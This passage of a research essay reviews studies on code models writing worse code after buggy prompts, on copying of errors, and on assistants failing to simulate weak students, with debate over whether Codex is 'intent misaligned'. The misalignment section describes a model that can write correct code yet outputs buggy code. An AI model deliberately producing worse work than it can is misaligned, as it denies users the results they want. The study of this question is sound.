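*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters that OpenAI trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. This training used the ordinary prediction objective, so Codex is a predictor in the same sense as Maia-2.

The main test in the paper, HumanEval, has 164 short programming problems. Each gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and an answer counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. For the experiment on bugs, the researchers used 158 of these problems and wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of them. Before each task, they placed three example problems with solutions, drawn at random from the 30 and never including the task itself. The three solutions were either all correct or all subtly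 wrong. The researchers also tested the models with no examples. The sampling temperature was 0.2, so the models mostly produced their most probable output.

One of the flawed examples should sort the letters within each word of a sentence and leave the words in order. Its last line is

`return " ".join(["".join(sorted(list(s))) for i in s.split(" ")])`

The loop calls each word `i`, but the code sorts `s`, the whole sentence. The function still works for a single word such as "hello" and gives the right answer for two of the three examples in its description. Given "Hello World!!!", it sorts all the characters of the sentence together and returns the result twice.

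Codex solved fewer problems after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. In some prompts, the researchers added a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs, but this helped only a little. The paper plots the success rates without listing them, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size.

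Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. A predictor that averages over possible authors would behave this way, because anyone could have written a file with no examples in it. But correct examples may also help by showing the expected format.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, suggested that the gap grows because larger models are better at picking up the correlation between earlier bugs and later ones. This is plausible, since a small model could easily miss a slip like `s` for `i`. But small models also solve fewer problems to begin with. On the full HumanEval test, a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, and one with 12 billion solved 28.8 per cent. If buggy examples reduced each model's correct answers by a quarter, the gap would grow from 3.3 percentage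 points to 7.2, even though the larger model was no more sensitive to bugs. If Shah is right, the proportional loss should also grow with model size.

In a related test in the same paper, Chen and colleagues asked Codex models for code that creates encryption keys and generated about 30,000 samples. They counted a result as clearly insecure if it used an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or an outdated mode of the AES cipher. The models' code often used insecure settings, but the rate didn't rise or fall consistently over a tenfold range of model sizes. The two results are compatible because detecting a subtle bug and adjusting to it is harder than predicting which settings programmers choose. Predicting settings mainly requires learning how common each one is, which even a small model can do.

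### Whether "misaligned" is the right word

Chen and colleagues used the experiment to illustrate their definition of capability. They call a model capable of a task if it has the capacity, possibly latent, to perform it. One sufficient sign is that people can get the model to do the task by prompting it, fine-tuning it on much less data than it originally trained on, altering the network directly, or using another technique that draws on existing abilities rather than adding new ones. Another is that the model can do a different task that requires this one.

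Under their definition, a model is "intent misaligned" if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell whether the user wants A or B. In the experiment, A is correct code and B is buggy code. The evidence that Codex could have written fewer bugs is that it did better after correct examples. To argue that it could tell which kind of code the user wants, the researchers assume that someone could easily fine-tune it to detect an instruction to write correct code. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

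The instruction's weak effect is unsurprising because Codex was not trained to follow instructions. A comment about bugs was just another line in the file, and programmers are more likely to write such a comment in a file that has bugs.

Shah liked the experiment because it seemed to capture the fear that dangerous AI systems would "know" how to do what we want but not be "motivated" to do it. A commenter objected that models like Codex are more like simulators of the processes that produce text than agents with goals. Codex learned to find the most probable continuation, so continuing buggy code with buggy code is what it was built to do. Shah replied that what matters is whether the model solves the user's problem. The objection would also apply to systems that exploit a badly specified reward, since they too do what their training rewarded. The commenter eventually accepted the word "misaligned"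 but still saw an advantage in a model with no motivation of its own, because people can redirect it just by changing the prompt.

Both sides expect the same behaviour from Codex but disagree about whether to judge it by its training objective or by the user's wishes. The paper's definition refers only to the user's wishes and the model's capabilities, so the commenter's point about training doesn't refute it. Chen and colleagues themselves raise a more serious difficulty, which is that buggy examples might simply disrupt the model. Codex would then be incapable of writing good code after such a prompt, and this would be a failure of robustness. Whether the definition applies therefore depends on why the code gets worse.

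### Three possible causes

A model might write worse code after bugs because it infers that the author is less competent. By the Bayesian reasoning described earlier, it should then predict more mistakes of every kind, including kinds that haven't appeared in the file. It might instead copy local patterns, whoever wrote them, in which case its new bugs should resemble the ones in the prompt. Or the buggy code might be so unlike the training data that the model performs worse in general, in which case strange but correct code should have a similar effect.

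Chen and colleagues doubt that disruption plays a large part, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they designed their bugs to look like common ones, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. The argument is sound for bugs like these, but at least one of their examples doesn't fit it. In the sample prompt that includes the sorting function, another of the three solutions isn't valid Python as printed, because it has a conditional expression with no "else". Errors like that are rarer in finished files than subtle bugs.

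*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) gives strong evidence that Codex copies code from its prompt. Jones and Steinhardt put an irrelevant function before each HumanEval problem, made up of the description of another randomly chosen problem and a single line of code. When that line was `pass`, a Python command that does nothing, Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9 to 3.0 per cent, and 92.7 per cent of its answers contained the same line. When the line printed "Hello world!", accuracy fell to 10.6 per cent, and Codex repeated the line 62.2 per cent of the time.

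Experienced programmers use `pass` as a placeholder for functions they haven't written yet, so lines like these aren't signs of incompetence. After one placeholder, it may be reasonable to predict another. That prediction requires guessing what sort of file this is, but not how good the programmer is.

In another experiment, Jones and Steinhardt showed Codex a wrong version of the function it had to write, ending in a loop that printed the inputs. If the prompt also included at least one line of the correct solution, between 32 and 61 per cent of Codex's answers contained the first line of that loop. Copying from the wrong version did not always make an answer wrong, since between 3 and 11 per cent of all answers used the loop and were still correct.

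Verbatim copying can't fully explain the results of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, because the bugs were in solutions to other problems. A bug such as sorting `s` instead of `i` can't be copied directly into a function that counts prime numbers. A model could copy something more abstract, such as the habit of using the wrong variable, but learning to continue a programmer's bad habits is close to inferring the programmer's skill.

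### When the bug is in the unfinished function

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, tested a situation closer to everyday programming, in which the model has to finish code that already contains a mistake. They took correct solutions to HumanEval problems, replaced one operator with its opposite, such as plus with minus, and cut the function off somewhere after the change. In one case, the altered line subtracts deposits from a bank balance instead of adding them. These changes produced 1,896 unfinished functions, each with a correct counterpart.

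The table shows the percentage of completed functions that passed their tests when the prompt contained a correct start, only the problem description, or the buggy start.

| Model and number of parameters | Correct start | No start | Buggy start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million | 43.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

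The models passed less often when given a buggy start to a function than when given no start. These figures don't show that the models wrote worse code after the bug, because they couldn't edit the start, and the researchers had checked that the original ending would fail after it. To pass, a model had to write an ending that avoided or undid the mistake, which would be hard for a good programmer too. In the Codex experiment, the bugs were in separate functions and could not break the new one, so any drop in correctness had to come from the new code.

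Dinh and colleagues inspected the larger CodeGen model's failures by hand. In 90 per cent of them, the model didn't react to the bug and wrote the same completion as it had without the bug. This counts against author inference in that model, because its new code was apparently no worse than usual and the function failed because of the existing mistake. But the models were small, and if Shah is right about size, larger ones would be more likely to notice the bug and adjust to it.

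A second dataset used real submissions to programming contests. Each buggy start came from a rejected program, and its correct counterpart came from the same person's later, accepted one. The two starts differed by at most 20 characters. The larger CodeGen model passed 37.8 per cent of the time after the correct starts and 4.3 per cent after the buggy ones. One small bug is limited evidence about a programmer's ability, so the bug left in the code explains the drop more easily than a lower estimate of the programmer's skill does.

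### Repeating historical bugs

Models also write bugs when the prompt contains no deliberate mistake. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 known bugs from open-source Java projects and gave seven language models the code up to the line where each bug had been. They compared the text of each model's next line with the historical bug and the later correction, because a single line can't be run on its own. On average, each model wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the correction and 149 that matched or resembled the bug.

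Guo and colleagues report that 44.44 per cent of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, although the counts in their main table give about 40 per cent. The share ranged from 15 per cent for Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, to 83 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Such exact repetition suggests memorisation, since the projects are public and the models had probably trained on them. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o and Gemma-7B on bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen. GPT-4o's share of identical bugs dropped to 21 per cent (117 of 567), while Gemma's was 19 per cent, slightly higher than before. Most of GPT-4o's earlier excess therefore seems to come from memorisation. The remaining identical bugs may be mistakes that people commonly make at that point in the code. A good predictor would make these too, just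 as a chess model that predicts novices' moves would play a blunder that most novices make.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) checked for memorisation more directly by using models whose training data is largely public. They searched that data for the buggy and fixed versions of 16,899 lines of Java. For 67 per cent of the pairs, neither version appeared. The models still wrote the buggy line more often than the fix for these pairs, though the tendency was strongest when only the buggy version had appeared. Memorisation makes the problem worse but doesn't seem to be the whole cause. The search may miss some relevant exposure, because it looks for each line together with the surrounding code, so the same mistake in a different file would count as unseen.

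The 3-billion and 15-billion-parameter versions of StarCoder2 behaved much alike in this test. As with the encryption keys, the code they were given had no planted bugs, and the models were predicting what programmers usually write. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, lists a similar finding for GitHub Copilot. In C and C++ code with known security flaws, Copilot reproduced the flaw about 33 per cent of the time and the fix about 25 per cent.

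Memorised bugs help explain why code models make mistakes, but they don't readily explain the Codex result. Chen and colleagues gave the models the same tasks after correct examples and after buggy ones. If Codex had memorised a wrong solution to a task, it should have written that solution in both conditions, unless the buggy examples made it easier to recall.

### Do newer models still do it?

Codex and CodeGen were close to pure predictors, but most coding models used today have had extensive post-training. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that such models can still perform worse after errors, though the drop is often much smaller if they reason before answering.

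The experiment that best rules out copying used arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though they judged each turn only by whether the latest addition was right. Accuracy was much higher after an equally long record with no errors, so length alone did not explain the drop.

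Each turn needed a new sum, so the model couldn't succeed or fail just by repeating an old answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict likely text learn to predict more errors after a record full of them, which is close to author inference. The effect was stronger in larger models, as in the Codex experiment. It disappeared in Alibaba's Qwen3 models when they reasoned at length before each answer. The wrong sums may also disrupt the model, since a long list of them is unusual text.

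Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each on 50 programming problems that it had failed at its first attempt. Each model then tried again, either with no errors in the conversation or after a wrong solution to the same problem. Accuracy fell by 36 per cent on average when the wrong solution appeared as the model's own answer in five earlier turns, and by 45 per cent when it appeared as a suggestion from the user.

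Much of this looks like copying, because the models also imitated correct solutions, including deliberately clumsy ones. Without an example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 different programs in 50 attempts at one problem. After five turns that showed the same working solution, it wrote the same program in all 50 attempts. The idea that a model infers it is continuing a weak author's code can't explain why it would stick so closely to a correct answer.

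In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told reasoning models to check a wrong draft before solving the problem again. On a test of reasoning about what short programs do, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B from 89 to 81 per cent, and that of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 61 to 42. The strongest models in the study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, took only the four mathematics tests. On any of these, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy by at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most about 4.

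Cheng and colleagues also used a number puzzle that let them measure how similar two solutions were in structure. Answers that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were more similar to it than answers written without a draft, even when the prompt said that the draft was wrong. We can't learn much from the warning about whether the models were inferring what kind of author wrote the draft, because it confirms that the author made a mistake. The similarity in structure is better evidence, and it suggests that the models were copying the draft.

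Reasoning removed the effect in the arithmetic task but not here, perhaps because the model tends to follow the reasoning in a draft of the same problem, while a list of old sums contains nothing it can reuse. None of these three studies repeats the Codex design, in which the bugs are in other functions, so they don't show whether a current coding model would write a worse new function because the rest of the file was buggy.

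### Changing only the author

To isolate the effect of the author's competence, an experiment would keep the code in the prompt the same and change only the evidence about who wrote it. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and Cai, 2026), a review of 114 papers on defects in generated code, names controlled experiments that trace defects to their causes as an open research need. Training data, prompts, model design and sampling can all contribute to a defect, and most experiments change more than one of them.

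The study by Nam and colleagues comes fairly close to testing whether the author's apparent competence matters, because it attributes the same kind of wrong code either to the user or to the model. But the error attributed to the model appeared five times and the one attributed to the user only once, and the wording differed too. Assistants also tend to agree with users regardless of how skilled the users seem, so we can't attribute the difference between the two drops in performance to the author's apparent competence.

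A cleaner test could use a file with notes on who wrote each function, like those kept by version-control software. Suppose programmer A wrote three buggy functions, and the notes attribute the next one to either A or programmer B. If the model infers skill from bugs, it should write better code for B than for A. If A's three functions were correct, it should write slightly worse code for B, because it has less evidence of B's skill. If copying or disruption explains the bugs instead, the attribution should make no difference in either case, since the code in the prompt is identical. The difference might be small, because colleagues on the same project tend to have similar standards. A model could also ignore the notes, so finding no difference would be hard to interpret.

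The kinds of bugs the model writes could also help show whether it is only copying errors from the prompt. Chen and colleagues measured how many tasks Codex failed, but other researchers could use their released data to repeat the experiment with examples that contain only off-by-one errors. If the model then made more mistakes of unrelated kinds, such as mishandling an empty list, local copying would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also probe the model for an estimate of the programmer's skill, as Karvonen did for chess players.

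Chen and colleagues suggest a remedy, which is to label the training data by code quality and give the model the "high quality" label when people use it. The label would work like the rating input in Maia-2. It would also make the test much easier, because researchers could leave the buggy file as it is, change the label, and see how much better the next function gets.

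## Assistants that fail to act as beginners

Chess networks play worse when researchers lower their rating input, and code models can write worse code when the preceding code contains bugs. But when a user asks an assistant to play a struggling student, it tends to keep giving correct answers.

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six language models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken. They told the models to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might not always be right. The pupils answered 69 per cent of the questions correctly, and the models between 95.6 and 98.5 per cent. More capable models were further from the pupils, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 95.8 per cent and GPT-5.4 scoring 97.4. Giving the instructions in Norwegian did not solve the problem.

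The wording of the prompt may explain part of the gap. If 69 per cent of pupils get each question right, the right answer is also the typical one, and a model that always gives the typical answer scores 100 per cent. A chess predictor at a low temperature leaves out the rarer mistakes in the same way. The models weren't reproducing the range of pupils' answers, but we can't tell from their scores whether they could have predicted which questions pupils find hard.

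Post-training may also be a cause, because it rewards correct answers and so may make wrong ones unlikely under any prompt. Another possible cause is that a phrase like "a typical 10-11 year old student" describes a weak reader much less exactly than millions of rated games describe a weak chess player. Even a model that makes the right number of mistakes may not make the ones a student would.

### The competence paradox

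In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this problem the competence paradox, in which a model trained to be broadly capable has to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert habits still shape its reasoning when it plays a novice.

The inability to unlearn can't fully explain why assistants fail to act as beginners, because Maia-2 has the same limitation and still blunders at its lowest rating setting. Its training rewarded accurate predictions of novices' moves at that setting, whereas a typical assistant's training rewards correct answers.

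As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues propose a written specification of what the simulated student knows. It should list the concepts and methods available to the student, the causes of the student's errors, and whether and how teaching changes the student's knowledge. They rank simulators on a scale from E0, where developers specify none of this, to E4, where developers fit the student's knowledge and learning to records of real people. The fifth-grader prompt is at E0.

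Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger one. This child would answer 35 to 52 − 27 and 45 to 63 − 28. A good simulator of the child should make the same mistake on every problem that needs borrowing, and its explanations should fit the mistake. It should also get 58 − 23 right, because that problem needs no borrowing. A model that just gives wrong answers now and then would meet none of these requirements.

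### Do detailed profiles help?

Yuan and colleagues make a conceptual argument, but Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*. They used a 15-question test on subtracting fractions, which 536 middle-school students had taken. The test draws on five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, so a student could have any of 32 combinations of skills. In one condition, the models had to predict a typical student's answers. In another, each simulated student received a random combination of skills, written as statements about what the student could and couldn't do.

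The profiles made a large difference. In the best case, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning switched on, random profiles raised the rank correlation between question difficulty for simulated and for real students from 0.24 to 0.86. (A value of 1 would mean the same order of difficulty.) The correlation reached 0.90 when each combination of skills was as common as among the real students, but the researchers had estimated those frequencies from the same 536 students' answers, so the result with random profiles is cleaner.

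The profiles also make the model's task easier. If a student can't borrow when subtracting, it's fairly clear which questions that student will miss. A number alone helps much less. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving a model a numerical ability score, on a scale used by test designers, had almost no effect until the researchers fine-tuned the model to use it. A chess rating is just as abstract, but Maia-2 learned what each rating band means from the games of players in that band.

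### Competence leakage in conversation

Even with a detailed profile, a model may fail to act as a beginner during a conversation. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied transcripts of teachers practising on simulated pupils. Each pupil had a written profile of what it knew, how it reasoned and which misconceptions it should keep. They call it competence leakage when a simulated pupil shows knowledge or skill beyond its profile.

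The study examined 3,339 utterances by simulated pupils in 130 transcripts. The transcripts were chosen because human reviewers had found at least one departure from the profile in each, so the results can't be used to estimate how common leakage is in general. The table gives percentages of these departures, not of all utterances. The last column covers pupils who recognised their own misconception or learned from the conversation when their profile ruled this out.

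| Lesson | Knowledge beyond the profile | Self-awareness or learning beyond the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, grade 1 | 36.5 | 7.7 |
| Subtraction with borrowing, grade 3 | 66.9 | 12.4 |
| Identifying a mystery substance, grade 5 | 55.4 | 10.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that excess competence was the main problem in all three lessons. For addition, though, the two kinds of leakage account for at most 44 per cent of the departures, so more than half were of other kinds.

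In a second experiment, the researchers took cases of leakage from the subtraction and science lessons and gave models the teacher's last question again. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupils in both lessons, broke the profile 61.7 per cent of the time in subtraction and 21.6 per cent in science when given only that question. When its instructions included the earlier conversation, the rates rose to 90.0 and 47.1 per cent. Tests that use isolated questions can therefore miss much of the problem. Xu and colleagues suggest that answering a teacher's questions competes with maintaining a misconception. A real child might also begin to drop a misconception after several hints, so some of what was counted as leakage could be realistic learning that the profile did not allow.

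More capable models generally leaked less, but in the Norwegian reading test they were less like the pupils. The difference may lie in the prompts. A detailed profile gives a model instructions to follow, which stronger models tend to do better, while the word "fifth-grader" leaves the model to work out what such a child doesn't know. The leakage comparison also puts GPT-5.3-chat at a disadvantage against newer models, because the researchers chose only situations in which it had already failed. More reasoning did not help in conversation, where GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more with high reasoning effort than with none.

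### Building the limits into the system

Developers can also restrict a model through the system built around it. *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) simulates students learning to program. One component, fitted to logs of nine student sessions, determines when the simulated student plans, writes code or debugs. Another tracks which concepts the student has mastered and can block some of them completely. A language model sets the next goal, and a separate call to the model writes the code for that goal without reconsidering the plan. When the simulated student is in an impulsive phase, the system also hides the details of any error messages.

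The main task was to write a program that simulates moving particles. The researchers ran each method 50 times with Gemini 2.0 Flash, for up to 30 steps per run. They report that the same type of error recurred in 7.8 per cent of runs with an ordinary prompt and 86.2 per cent with BEAGLE. The model solved the task every time with the ordinary prompt and in 10 per cent of runs with BEAGLE. Runs averaged about six steps with the ordinary prompt and 29 with BEAGLE. Errors have more chances to recur in longer runs, so the difference in recurrence partly reflects the difference in success.

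Recurrence depends on more than run length. When the researchers combined planning and coding in a single call, runs still averaged 26 steps, but recurrence fell to 65.3 per cent. They suggest that the combined model silently corrected its own flawed plans. Adding a few examples to the ordinary prompt raised recurrence from 7.8 to 56.7 per cent, so much of the gap came from how little the original prompt specified.

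Wang and colleagues consider BEAGLE's rate realistic because it falls between the ordinary prompt's 7.8 per cent and the 92.0 per cent of SimStudent, an older program that follows fixed rules. A rate measured in real students would be a better benchmark. They also showed a mix of real and simulated sessions to 71 people, who told them apart correctly 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The sessions therefore look plausible, but their errors may not be the ones a particular student would make.

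Part of BEAGLE's success comes from withholding information. Even an expert who couldn't see an error message might repeat the error. Balog and Bakken propose a similar remedy for the reading test, in which the model first extracts a limited number of statements from the text and then has to answer from those alone. They report that this brings the simulated pupils much closer to real ones. Both methods make the task harder for a capable model, whereas Maia-2 is given the whole board and predicts what a novice would do.

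### Is post-training to blame?

The most direct test is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using transcripts of psychology experiments involving 208,021 people. They measured how much probability each model gave to people's responses, using the same loss that trains a predictor. Post-trained models gave those responses less probability in almost every comparison. The average difference was small: 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Across versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the difference for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models became better at predicting people.

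Reasoning tasks showed some of the largest differences, which fits the idea that training for correct answers overrides the mistakes a base model has learned to predict. Binz and colleagues found that models' first choices matched people's less often after post-training, so post-training did more than make the models more confident in the same answers.

They also found that adding details about a participant, such as age, education and questionnaire results, hardly changed the models' predictions, even in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter. The same was true of base models, so post-training can't be the reason. Apparently, either a short description contains too little information about how someone will respond, or the models can't use it.

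*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to use a model's knowledge of people. In emulation, the model answers as one person at a time and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, the model directly predicts what share of people would choose each option. The researchers compared three pairs of models on 59 survey questions about economic issues. The table shows the average error, which is the percentage of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the real one.

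| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

The post-trained models were much worse at emulation but generally slightly better at estimation. They evidently still had information about the range of human opinion that their in-character answers didn't reflect. Their answers were also much more alike than the base models' answers, even at a high sampling temperature. *SimBench* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which base models predict people better on divisive questions and post-trained models do better where most people agree.

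Opinion questions have no correct answers, so a reward for correctness can't directly explain this result. Post-training seems to narrow a model's answers more generally, and on a test of skill the answers would tend to narrow towards the correct one. It is less clear that assistants can estimate what students find difficult. According to The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*, the average correlation between models' rankings of question difficulty and students' results was below 0.5. GPT-5's correlation was 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44.

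Post-training doesn't make weak performance impossible, as Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, found with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Told to act as a student of low ability, Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91 per cent of them, but a post-trained Olmo model with 32 billion parameters solved only 19 per cent. The researchers then strengthened the prompt's influence by changing the scores from which the model picks each token:

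z = z_student + α(z_student − z_default),

where z_student contains the scores under the student prompt, z_default those under an ordinary assistant prompt, and α sets how far to exaggerate the difference. With α = 1, Qwen's accuracy as a weak student fell to 31.5 per cent, and with α = 2 to 11 per cent.

This resembles adding a skill vector to a chess network, except that it changes the output scores instead of the activations. A large α also does some general damage to accuracy. When Qwen played a student of high ability, its accuracy fell from 92.5 per cent to 75.5 per cent at α = 2. But at α = 1 it was still 90 per cent, so damage alone can't explain the weak student's much lower accuracy. The student prompt had already shifted the model's scores towards wrong answers, but usually not far enough to change its answer.

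### The right score with the wrong mistakes

Dong and colleagues measured how many problems the simulated student got wrong, not whether the mistakes were realistic. Suppose a pupil answers 70 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. A simulator that makes 30 mistakes at random gets the same score. On average, it is wrong on only nine of the 30 questions the pupil missed, and it picks the pupil's wrong option on three of those nine. Adding the 49 questions that both get right, it matches the pupil's answer on 52 of the 100 questions. A model that answers everything correctly would match on 70. A simulator that makes the right number of mistakes can therefore predict an individual's answers less accurately than a model that makes none, unless its mistakes are also the right ones.

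Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* that asking models to perform at a particular grade level changed their results, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average student across subjects and grades. Kochmar told Education Week (2025) that it is very difficult to make models answer incorrectly, and harder still to make their errors follow a particular pattern. Kochmar also found that simulated students fail in different ways from human ones. In an informal experiment in July 2026, strong models could approximate the level of weaker ones but not a particular model's errors.

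One way to avoid this problem is to use a model that is actually weak. In *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students*, Que, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the strengths and weaknesses of students with those of several language models, then simulated each student with the most similar model. They report that this worked better than using any single model for everyone. The original Maia project took a similar approach with its nine networks.

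Another approach is to train on the student's own record. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small post-trained Qwen model on the records of many learners in one subject, then trained a separate copy for each person. They simulated 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students.

In chess, the simulators predicted a player's exact move 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for Maia-2 and 23.2 per cent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's prompt included a description of the player and some of their recent games. In one position, three players chose three different moves. Maia-2 predicted the same move for all of them, GPT-5.4 got all three wrong, and the simulators got all three right. Maia-2 was at a disadvantage because it was given only the players' ratings, while each simulator was trained on about 1,000 of its player's records. GPT-5.4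 may have scored low because it is poor at choosing plausible chess moves, rather than because it played too well.

The advantage was much smaller in mathematics, where the simulators chose the student's own answer 63.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 61.2 per cent. With only about 1,000 test answers, that difference could be due to chance. The scores also count students' correct answers, so they don't isolate how well a simulator predicts mistakes. Even so, the model's accuracy in mathematics was only 49.2 per cent before this training. Binz and colleagues likewise found that Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human responses, predicted people better in experiments it hadn't seen. Further training that rewards the responses people actually gave can evidently make a model more human-like.

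Yang and colleagues also measured how the simulators responded to a tutor's advice after a mistake. In chess, the simulators switched to the recommended move 91 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-5.4. However, the test always treated the correct move as the right answer, even if the real player would have made a different move after the same advice. A simulator that accepted every correction would get a perfect score, even if it stood in for a student who often misunderstands the tutor.

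## Whether a predictor has a skill level of its own

People usually think of a chess player as having a skill level, even if the player does worse when tired or distracted. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but the bad light lowers only his performance, not his competence.

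Bad light interferes with what Kevin is trying to do, but a low rating setting specifies whom Maia-2 should imitate, and the model's training rewarded accurate predictions of bad moves as much as good ones. It is therefore misleading to describe Maia-2 as a strong player that performs badly at low settings. There are at least five ways to judge how good such a network is, and they give different results for Maia-2.

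### Five answers

The simplest answer is that a model is as good as its default behaviour. Users meet that behaviour, and anyone can measure it without guessing at hidden ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators often care most about what a model can do where people actually use it. They conclude that a language model whose harmful answers are all blocked by a perfect filter keeps its general ability to write them, but that the model and filter together lack it. Similarly, visitors to a website that offered Maia-2 only at ratings below 1200 could get only a weak game from it.

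This answer leaves out an obvious difference between some networks. The original Maia network for 1100-rated players learned only from their games. If the website offered both this network and Maia-2, visitors might find them equally weak. But changing one input would make Maia-2 much stronger, and the original Maia has no such input.

Another answer equates skill with a predictor's best performance under any prompt or rating. Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning researchers reason this way, taking a model to be able to do something if it does so reliably under some set of conditions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly treats a capability as an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve, because such a bound is useful for assessing risk.

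The word "reliably" matters because a model can produce almost any output by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce a correct proof, but nobody would credit it with mathematical ability. The conditions also mustn't supply the answer. If a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the reply "57" is no evidence that the model can add. Maia-2's rating input is too limited to cause this problem, as long as the tester uses one setting for all positions. A language model's prompt can contain a complete solution, so it is harder to tell how much of the performance comes from the model.

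A prompt is only one way to draw on what a network's weights contain, and it may not be the best one. That is a reason to count the best performance a small intervention can recover, as Chen and colleagues did when they defined capability for Codex. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned network as a new model, but they consider fine-tuning that takes very little computation indirect evidence that the original already had the ability.

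The intervention has to be too small to teach the skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text, so most of the recovered skill must already have been in the model. Larger interventions are harder to interpret. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites an experiment in which small language models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. There is no sharp boundary between these cases, so a skill level measured this way depends on the size of the intervention.

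A more radical answer is that a predictor's only skill is prediction. The loss measures that skill, and the playing strength belongs to the people the model imitates. When Maia-2 predicts a blunder that most novices would make, it has done its task well, even though the move is bad. Researchers already rank these networks by prediction. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on adding search to human-like chess networks, calls Maia-3 the most accurate current predictor of human moves, but that ranking doesn't measure how well Maia-3 plays. Maia-2 predicts only about 53 per cent of moves correctly, but this may be much better than it looks, because even the best possible predictor would fall well short of 100 per cent.

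Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects that this sort of argument confuses levels of description. In the sense in which a language model only predicts the next token, it argues, a person only predicts the next piece of sensory data, yet nobody concludes that people can't play chess. Another difficulty is that the version of ChessFormer trained on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500 at a low temperature, so its strength can't be that of any player it imitated.

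The remaining answer is that no single number describes a model's skill, only a function from conditions to performance. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, defend a version of it. They compare capabilities to fragility. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. To measure its fragility, we would vary the force and find out how the probability of breaking changes. For an AI system, they write the corresponding function as

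p(v | π, θ),

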